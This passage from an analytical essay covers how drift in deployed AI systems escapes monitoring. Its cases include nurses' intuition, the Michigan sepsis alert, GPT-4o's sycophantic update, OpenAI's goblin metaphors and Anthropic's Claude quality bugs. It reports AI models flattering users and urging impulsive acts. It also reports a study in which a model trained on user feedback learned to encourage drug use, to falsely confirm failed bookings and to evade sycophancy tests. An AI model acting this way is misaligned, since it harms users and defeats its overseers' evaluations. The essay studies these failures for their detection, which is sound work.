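Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of neonatal nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. The researchers asked about specific incidents in detail and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

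The opening case comes from interviews with 19 nurses, which Klein and colleagues trace to a 1989 project. A follow-up confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme. This suggests that careful interviewing can turn a hunch into something others can look for, but it does not establish how often the nurses' hunches were right.

Militello first asked each nurse for a case in which a suspicion had proved correct, then for others in which the nurse had been wrong or had missed the disease. Such interviews can reveal how nurses think, but the mix of successes and failures depends on what the interviewer asks for. To her surprise, she also found few differences between 14 experts, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five nurses with one to three years there. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the necessary strategies,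 but with only five less experienced nurses, the study could easily have missed a difference.

More evidence comes from general wards, where hospitals monitor patients much as teams monitor AI systems. A rapid response team is called when a vital sign, such as heart rate or blood pressure, passes a set limit. Some hospitals also let nurses call the team simply because they are worried. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) is a review of research on what causes this worry. It covers 18 studies (nine qualitative, five quantitative and four mixed-methods), selected from 4,006 database records and a few other sources.

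The reported reasons for worry were condensed into 37 signs under ten headings. Some involve the measured vital signs, including changes too small to trigger a call, such as breathing slightly faster than the day before. Others fall outside the usual measurements, including agitation, new pain, a patient saying they feel unwell, and a recovery that is not following its expected course. One heading covers nurses who were convinced that something was wrong but could not say why. In seven of the studies, nurses were worried before the vital signs worsened.

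Douw and colleagues are cautious about this result. Most of the studies had methodological weaknesses, and most did not set out primarily to examine worry. The evidence was largely retrospective, so a nurse who knew that a patient had later collapsed might remember being more worried than she had been. Studies that begin with patients who deteriorated can also leave out the many times a nurse worried about a patient who recovered. The review found it unclear whether patients do better when nurses can call for help because they are worried.

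Hindsight is less of a problem if nurses record their worry before anyone knows the outcome. In *The fifth vital sign*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses at the Mayo Clinic score their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift, and again whenever it changed. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts, covering 3,185 patients and 169 outcome events, and report that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

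With about one event for every 184 patient-shifts, even a useful warning will usually not be followed by an event. If nurses were worried before 80% of events and in only 5% of other shifts (both percentages are invented for illustration), they would give about 135 correct warnings and 1,550 false ones. A practitioner who reports drift in a system that seldom changes has the same problem.

"Worry" is also not a standard measurement. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 articles because the word's meaning is not always clear. A five-point scale makes the scores easier to count, but two nurses may still use it differently.

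Like nurses, people who work with AI systems may notice trouble while every measured value is within its limits, but their worry may be less reliable than nurses' worry. A nurse can spend ten years learning the signs of sepsis in a newborn because those signs are stable. Someone who works with a frequently updated AI system has less time to learn its signs of trouble, which may change with each update.

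### Dataset shift and the Michigan sepsis alert

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2021), discusses clinicians' role in detecting drift. Dataset shift here means a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it now receives, which makes it perform worse. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to note when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, and to ask often whether their practice has changed or is unusual. They also list changes to watch for, some of which appear in the table.

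| What has changed | Example | What clinicians should report |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An update to the records software alters how it defines a measurement | A model that seems to behave differently for some patients after the update |
| Population and setting | Wider use of statins makes predictions of heart disease inaccurate | A model that starts to predict risks that are consistently too high or too low |
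| Behaviour | New payment rules lead hospitals to record sepsis more often | A model that relies on diagnostic codes |

Ward staff can recognise some of these changes more easily than a monitoring team can from a dashboard. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a melanoma classifier whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen. Staff who begin marking lesions before photographing them know that their practice has changed, and could warn the monitoring team before the team has any results.

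Other changes would be very hard for a clinician to see. In another example from the supplement, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched its data-management software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Clinicians may have seen nothing different at the bedside, and a change log would have been a better place to look.

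Clinicians would also find it hard to notice that predicted risks have become consistently too low. Of 20 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about four should need intensive care. If their actual risk has risen to 36%, as in the earlier winter virus example, about seven would be expected to need it. A clinician who sees those patients over several weeks without keeping a tally could easily miss the difference.

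The letter's main example is a sepsis alert made by the records company Epic and used at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scores the risk of sepsis in the next six hours on a scale from 0 to 100, and at Michigan a score of 6 triggered an alert. In April 2020, the hospital's AI governing committee switched the model off because of spurious alerts. According to the letter, the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

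In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, says that nurses reported a large rise in alerts, to levels that felt untenable, and that this ultimately led to the pause. Neither account mentions an automatic monitor that warned earlier, but there may have been one.

The nurses' reports also prompted researchers to measure alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. With a threshold of 6, total alerts per day rose by 43% after the pandemic began, while patient numbers fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2).

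A change of that size would be obvious on a simple chart of daily alerts, so the case is poor evidence that clinicians can detect drift that stays within a monitoring tolerance. The nurses may have needed no special insight into the model to notice that they were constantly responding to its alerts. Their reports were valuable because they led somebody to act and then count the alerts.

The rise in alerts also does not show how much the model had deteriorated. Singh gives two possible explanations for the rise. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to trigger an alert even if the model worked as before. The model could also have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed. Under either explanation, the nurses could be right that the workload had become unmanageable. The hospital would need to know which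 patients actually had sepsis to tell the two explanations apart.

### Losing the skill to notice

The letter by Finlayson and colleagues depends on clinicians having their own judgement to compare with the model's. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which is known as automation bias. The letter's supplement gives the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that it helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to stay vigilant and hospitals to provide continuing education, but asking for vigilance seems a weak remedy because people may not notice when their own vigilance lapses.

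These findings concern people's attention while using an aid. Deskilling, a lasting loss of the ability to do the task without one, is a separate problem, and the mammography example does not show that it occurred. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest how it could happen. Skilled intuition comes from practice with feedback, and a system that performs most of the task removes much of both.

How much practice people keep depends on how the work is divided between them and the AI system. The imaging specialists at Mayo still correct the algorithm's outlines and draw the arteries themselves when it fails, so they continue to use their knowledge of anatomy. If an AI system signs off normal chest X-rays alone, radiologists see fewer normal ones and may gradually lose their sense of how much normal images vary. Having them keep reading a random selection, proposed earlier as a check on the AI,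 would also keep them in practice. New staff may never have done the task without the system, in which case they have no earlier standard for judging its output.

Using a system all day builds familiarity with it. A programmer who has written most of his code with an AI assistant for the past two years may notice within an hour that its replies have become longer or slower, but miss a fault in the code that he would once have caught.

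## Changes in manner that the evaluations did not measure: GPT-4o and the goblin metaphors

Suppose a developer scores each version of a chatbot by the share of test questions it answers correctly. An update then makes every answer begin by praising the question but changes nothing else. Users notice in their first conversation, but the score cannot change because it depends only on whether the answers are correct. Adding more test questions or setting an alarm for any change in the score would not help the developer detect the difference.

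A coverage gap exists when no performance indicator depends on some quality of the output, so that quality can change by any amount without breaching a tolerance. More labels or better slices can help when a sample is too small or an average hides a change, but closing a coverage gap requires a new measurement, which somebody first has to think of.

Evaluations are likely to miss changes in tone, wording and length because, as Wu, Li and colleagues point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), an answer can be correct and still be tiresome to read. A change of tone can also bring errors that the developer's usual tests miss. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five language models on real conversations in which they had reworded the chatbot's replies to sound warmer. The warm models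 scored about the same as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

On four other sets of questions, covering medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Two models that the researchers retrained to sound colder showed little or no decline in accuracy, so warmth was probably the cause. A developer who ran only the first three tests would have found nothing wrong with four of the five warm models. The four question sets that revealed the problem were already in wide use, so the developer would have missed it because of the choice of tests.

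### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The change made ChatGPT less useful for tasks such as reviewing business plans, because its praise had become a poor guide to whether a plan was any good.

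OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

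OpenAI reviewed its models in four ways before a launch. One was an A/B test, a live comparison in which users randomly receive one of two versions.

| Review | What it examined | How flattery could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of tasks | Not directly, because no launch test tracked sycophancy |
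| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaves when experienced model designers spend a long time using it | As a tester's impression |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Only if it affected those answers |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | As higher approval, if users enjoyed it |

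The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, some expert testers noticed the change and said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

A *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), suggests that some employees were more specific. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too prone to prolonging conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which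 the article places before the launch. Both accounts could be true, since employees may have discussed the problem on Slack without mentioning it in their test feedback. But if the article is right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's description suggests.

OpenAI chose to launch the update, which had good results, despite a few subjective remarks. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the model's flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

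OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block future releases. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right for this launch, but it is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had been uneasy about a version that then caused no trouble. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how much weight OpenAI should have given a remark like "slightly off".

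Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to its late-March release, which was itself among the updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too "sycophant-y". OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that release's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that compared the April version only with the March one would therefore have understated how far ChatGPT had drifted, in the same way that small losses can add up across approved versions.

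### A reward that was also the measure

OpenAI could not detect the flattery with the A/B test because training had begun to reward answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the test checked, among other things, whether the new version earned more of them. If flattery earned more thumbs-ups, it would improve both the reward and the test result.

Suppose users approve of 70% of useful answers and 30% of useless ones, and flattery adds ten percentage points to both. The old version never flatters and is useful 80% of the time, so its approval is

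0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

The new version always flatters and is useful only 70% of the time. Its approval is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

Approval has risen by six points although usefulness has fallen by ten. A tolerance on approval limits how far approval may fall, so a rise triggers no alarm. Testing more users would only make the team more certain of the six-point gain.

The A/B test also measured usage patterns and side-by-side preferences, which OpenAI does not describe as part of the new reward. Flattery can improve these measures too. Four employees told the *Times* that users who received the new version were more likely to return to it daily.

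In an independent experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right in the conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. An A/B test that measured only approval would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot, even though it gave worse advice.

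The test may still have measured approval correctly. The people who tried the update apparently liked it, while the public complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone might enjoy praise in one answer but stop believing it after the fiftieth, or act on bad advice a week later, and a click made straight after the answer cannot reflect either.

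A measure is a useful check on a reward only if it can get worse when the reward improves. The expert testers' impressions could do that because, according to OpenAI's description, training did not reward the model for pleasing them, so a version that earned more thumbs-up could still strike them as worse.

### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Nobody had a test for this habit, whereas researchers had studied sycophancy for years before the GPT-4o update.

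OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider the increases especially alarming at the time.

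That was a reasonable judgement if the word was still rare. A 175% rise could mean an increase from 40 to 110 mentions per million responses (figures invented for illustration). A simple search of a million responses would show the increase, but a panel that read 1,000 would probably find no goblins before or after the change. Most users would never see one, and a single goblin in a metaphor does no harm.

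The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and both employees and users noticed. This time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it, since (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

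The prompt alone could not explain why the habit had grown from version to version, or why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI examined answers that models had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI explains the spread as a loop:

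1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

A loop like this can keep a habit going after its original source is gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed immediately, and the company added an instruction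 to suppress the words.

The explanation is plausible, but the 76.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness, so the word itself may not have caused the higher scores. The figure also doesn't show how large the score differences were. A better test would be to retrain a model without the Nerdy reward and compare the results, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

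OpenAI wrote both the goblin account and the main account of the GPT-4o update, and outsiders cannot check its traffic counts or training data. The *Times* interviews provide a partial check on the GPT-4o case. In the goblin case, outsiders could at least confirm the remedy. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that a file OpenAI had published with the Codex software included an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons. OpenAI also chose which incidents to write up, so these two cannot show how often its testers' impressions are right.

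### From an impression to a count

OpenAI decided what to count based on the safety researcher's impression. A team listing possible verbal tics would have had no reason to pick "goblin" from the tens of thousands of words in a language. A few sightings could not establish that the word had become more common, but they were enough to suggest a search, which provided the evidence.

Software might have found the word without anyone suspecting it first. Wu and colleagues describe a study that searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had risen unusually fast, as a sign that authors were writing with language models. A developer could compare the vocabulary of two model versions in a similar way. But the list of changed words would be long, because word use also changes when users bring new topics or a product gains new features, and somebody would have to decide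 which entries mattered.

That decision involves reading the answers. When OpenAI looked for other creature words, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. For this reason, Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses in which a pattern occurs and the share in which it occurs and a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. If more people ask about pond life, "frog" will rise on the first measure but hardly at all on the second.

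No one followed up the expert testers' unease about GPT-4o with such a count before the launch. The phrase "tone and style" gives colleagues little to search for. If a tester had reported that the model praised eight of her ten questions, a colleague could have put the same questions to the old version that afternoon. OpenAI did have a count for the goblins in November, but it had not decided how many would be too many. It looked into the cause only after the habit became much more obvious in GPT-5.4.

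### Would a new metric after each case be enough?

Once somebody has found a fault, a developer can test for it, though this may not close the gap completely. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and a search for creature words is easy to automate. Such tests make a known fault less likely to return unnoticed, and they let a developer compare versions. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5 an average sycophancy score of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, and its successor, Opus 5.5, a slightly better 1.60.

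*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) released a public set of sycophancy tests and used it on assistants including OpenAI's own GPT-4. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed its own evaluation in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have closed the gap in its sycophancy testing before April 2025 by adding an existing kind of test to its launch process, but it could not have done the same for the goblin metaphors.

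A metric may also cover only part of the fault it is named after. Early sycophancy tests mostly checked whether a model agreed with the user's explicit statements. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that tells them they did nothing wrong disagrees with them but may be telling them what they want to hear. A test that counts agreement would miss this kind of flattery.

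Such tests can also miss much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users approved when the model encouraged them to take drugs, and others when it claimed that a failed booking had gone through. The model soon learned to do both, but its scores on the 2023 sycophancy tests and on a test for toxic language often hardly changed.

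In another version of the experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice, and the differences in test scores disappeared. These results show that a model can pass a test for sycophancy after learning an extreme form of it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment does not measure how common the problem is in real products.

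Once developers have a metric, they may want to train on it. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, the model looked better on the tests but was hardly less harmful in the simulated therapy conversations. They also tried having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. A developer who turns a new sycophancy test into a reward could repeat the mistake made with the thumbs-up data, so it seems wise to keep some tests out of training.

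People have also begun to complain about other qualities. Wu and colleagues collected public comments on models available in September 2026. One user found the prose of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra denser and harder to read than earlier versions' prose. Another criticised the convoluted wording of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash but praised its work on several technical tasks. Other users found some new models' writing clearer than before. These are isolated posts, often without the full prompts and answers, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

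Wu and colleagues treat such posts as suggestions for what to test, and recommend scoring readability separately from task completion. Neither a sycophancy test nor a count of goblin metaphors would detect dense prose, so a developer who added both after the earlier cases would still depend on readers to report that the answers had become hard to follow.

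## Faults that reached a small share of uses: Claude in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. Even a test that measures the right thing can miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. Most requests still work normally, so the average barely changes, an effect known as dilution.

### How a fault disappears into an average

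Suppose a chatbot handles 80% of requests correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60% for 0.8% of requests. The overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, to 79.84%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a team comparing the periods before and after the fault would need about 980,000 scored requests from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the fault spread to 16% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 requests from each period would be enough.

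A team that knew which requests were affected could detect the fault by comparing only about 80 of them with about 80 others. The fault has a large effect on the requests it reaches, but a random sample of 500 requests would contain only about four of those.

Users see individual answers rather than the average. If 0.8% of requests are affected and the software routes each one independently, someone who sends ten requests has an 8% chance of at least one affected request, and someone who sends 100 has a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), so heavy users tend to encounter a fault first. But a single affected request is hard to notice, because it fails 40% of the time instead of 20%, and someone who sends 100 requests expects about 20 failures anyway.

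With sticky routing, a conversation tends to stay on the server that handled its earlier messages. The table compares fully independent with fully sticky routing for 10,000 conversations of 50 requests each, when 0.8% of all requests go to faulty servers.

| | Independent routing | Sticky routing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 79.84% | 79.84% |
| Conversations with at least one affected request | about 3,300 | 80 |
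| Affected requests in each of those conversations | 1.2 on average | 50 |
| Expected failures in each of those conversations | 10.2 | 20 |
| Expected failures in a normal conversation | 10 | 10 |

Under sticky routing, the users in those 80 conversations see twice as many failures as usual. Only about one normal conversation in a thousand has 20 or more failures, so these users have good reason to complain, though everyone else can reasonably doubt them. The overall success rate is the same in both cases. By scoring each type of server separately, a team could find the fault with about 80 requests per type.

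### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that answers from Anthropic's language model, Claude, had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the Claude models, which Anthropic sells in sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

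| Bug | Began | Models affected | What went wrong | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions; obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

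The 0.8% and 16% used above come from the routing error, which initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic does not publish how much quality these requests lost, so the 20 points in the example are only an illustration. It also does not say what share of requests the other two bugs affected.

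About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Because the routing was sticky, some had many. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A programmer using Claude Code could therefore have had a bad week while a colleague using the same model through Google saw no change.

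Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Load balancing determines which machine handles a request and should not affect the answer, so engineers had little reason to suspect it.

If the affected requests lost 20 points, a large company could probably have detected the fault at its peak by scoring 2,600 live requests, provided they passed through the live routing. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server would not reveal a routing error, however many questions it contained. Anthropic does not describe the path its evaluations took, but it later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

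### A bug that came and went

The compiler bug was hard to detect for a different reason. To produce each word or word fragment, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and chooses at random among the most likely ones. On Google's TPUs, this calculation is split across several chips, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used more precise 32-bit ones. Different steps could therefore rank different candidates as the most probable, and the most probable candidate was sometimes dropped from the list.

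Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable candidates. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

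Whether the bug appeared depended on factors such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. An engineer who reran a user's failed prompt might well get a good answer and conclude that the user had been unlucky or mistaken. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the change there as a precaution. It removed the change from Opus 3 after noticing user reports that fitted the bug.

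Silent errors of this kind also occur in other companies' software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved cases from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. About 19% came purely from limited numerical precision, with no logical mistake in the code. In another case, Google's Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a standard benchmark without triggering an error message, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. The cases came from a search of public bug reports, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

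*FailureAtlas* (2026) argues that silent errors are under-represented in bug reports because ordinary monitoring is built to find obvious failures such as crashes. This is plausible, but the paper's catalogue lists only two silent errors, too few to show how common they are.

### Why the 2025 evaluations missed the loss

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and releases them to small groups first. It says these evaluations missed what users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

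A fault has little effect on the pass rate if the assistant corrects most of the errors it causes, much as it has little effect on overall averages if most requests are unaffected. Suppose a coding assistant normally completes 80 of 100 tasks, and a fault then causes one wrong step in half of all tasks. The assistant corrects 95% of these errors. Of the 80 tasks that would have succeeded, 40 now contain a wrong step and two fail because of it, so the pass rate drops only from 80% to 78%. A programmer watching the assistant sees it go wrong in half of all tasks, and has to wait while it backtracks or step in to correct it. Tests that score only the finished code do not measure this extra work.

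Privacy rules were another obstacle. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers might know that many people were unhappy but be unable to read the answers they were unhappy with. The controls protect users, and Anthropic did not propose lifting them. It promised better tools for investigating complaints within the privacy rules and asked users to send specific examples.

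### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Six months later, programmers who used Claude Code heavily complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected two related products, but not direct use of the model through Anthropic's API.

| Change | In force | Most exposed users | What Anthropic knew before release |
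|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Those who kept the default | Known loss: its tests showed slightly lower intelligence |
| Discarded past reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those who returned to a session after more than an hour | Unseen: the code passed every review and test |
| Limits on answer length | 16 to 20 April | Those who used Claude Code for programming | Unseen: weeks of testing showed no decline |

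The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort on most tasks, but it was much faster and avoided the apparent freezes that had prompted the change. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile and told users about it in a message inside the program. InfoQ writes that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three issues, but they had measured the loss in this case. A more sensitive test would have changed the decision only if it had shown a larger loss.

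After the release, users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. Some of them may not have known that the setting was causing their trouble, though a product team could read their choice as satisfaction. Anthropic eventually restored the higher default because customers said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. It later called the original change the wrong trade-off.

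### The lost reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so the model can use it when deciding what to do next. The change of 26 March was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program would delete the older reasoning once, then keep everything after that.

A bug made the program repeat the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, so each new request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported that it was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools.

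The repeated deletions also kept the system from reusing work it had stored from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this explains complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. The same bug therefore probably caused both these complaints and the seemingly unrelated ones about quality.

The change got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. After starting to investigate, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A typical benchmark task starts in a new session and runs without a break, so it would never trigger the bug.

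Some users encountered the bug constantly. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in sessions he has left idle for an hour or longer than in recently started ones, and he had 11 of those idle sessions open as he wrote. A programmer who started a new session for each task might never have encountered the bug.

### The limit on length

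Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write long answers. To shorten them, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the chosen evaluations.

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the limit may have cut useful working along with unnecessary text.

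A drop of this size is easy to miss. If the 3% drop means three percentage points from a base of 80%, comparing two separate sets of 500 questions, as in the earlier example, would detect it only about 21% of the time. The 3% result is also somewhat uncertain because Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or a confidence interval. A team that tests many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models.

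### Why overlapping faults look like noise

Suppose users normally send 400 complaints a day, and three unrelated faults each add 30. If people complain independently, chance typically moves the normal daily total by about 20, so one fault would be hard to see. Together the three faults raise the expected total to 490, which is clearly unusual. Engineers then fix one of them, and the expected total falls to 460, but chance alone typically makes two such days differ by about 31. The fix may seem to have achieved nothing, and the engineers might abandon a correct diagnosis.

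Users also complained about different things. In late August 2025, one person might have reported a Thai word in an English answer from Opus 4.1, and another a general decline in Sonnet 4. No single model, date or platform accounted for both. Anthropic writes that this looked like random, inconsistent degradation. In 2026, a programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle had no reason to complain until 16 April, while others had been complaining since early March.

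Complaints are easier to interpret when sorted by symptom. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer is normally so rare that a few reports suggest a fault. After the 2025 case, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Complaints that the model seems "less intelligent" are much harder to interpret, because some users make them every day.

### What staff could not see

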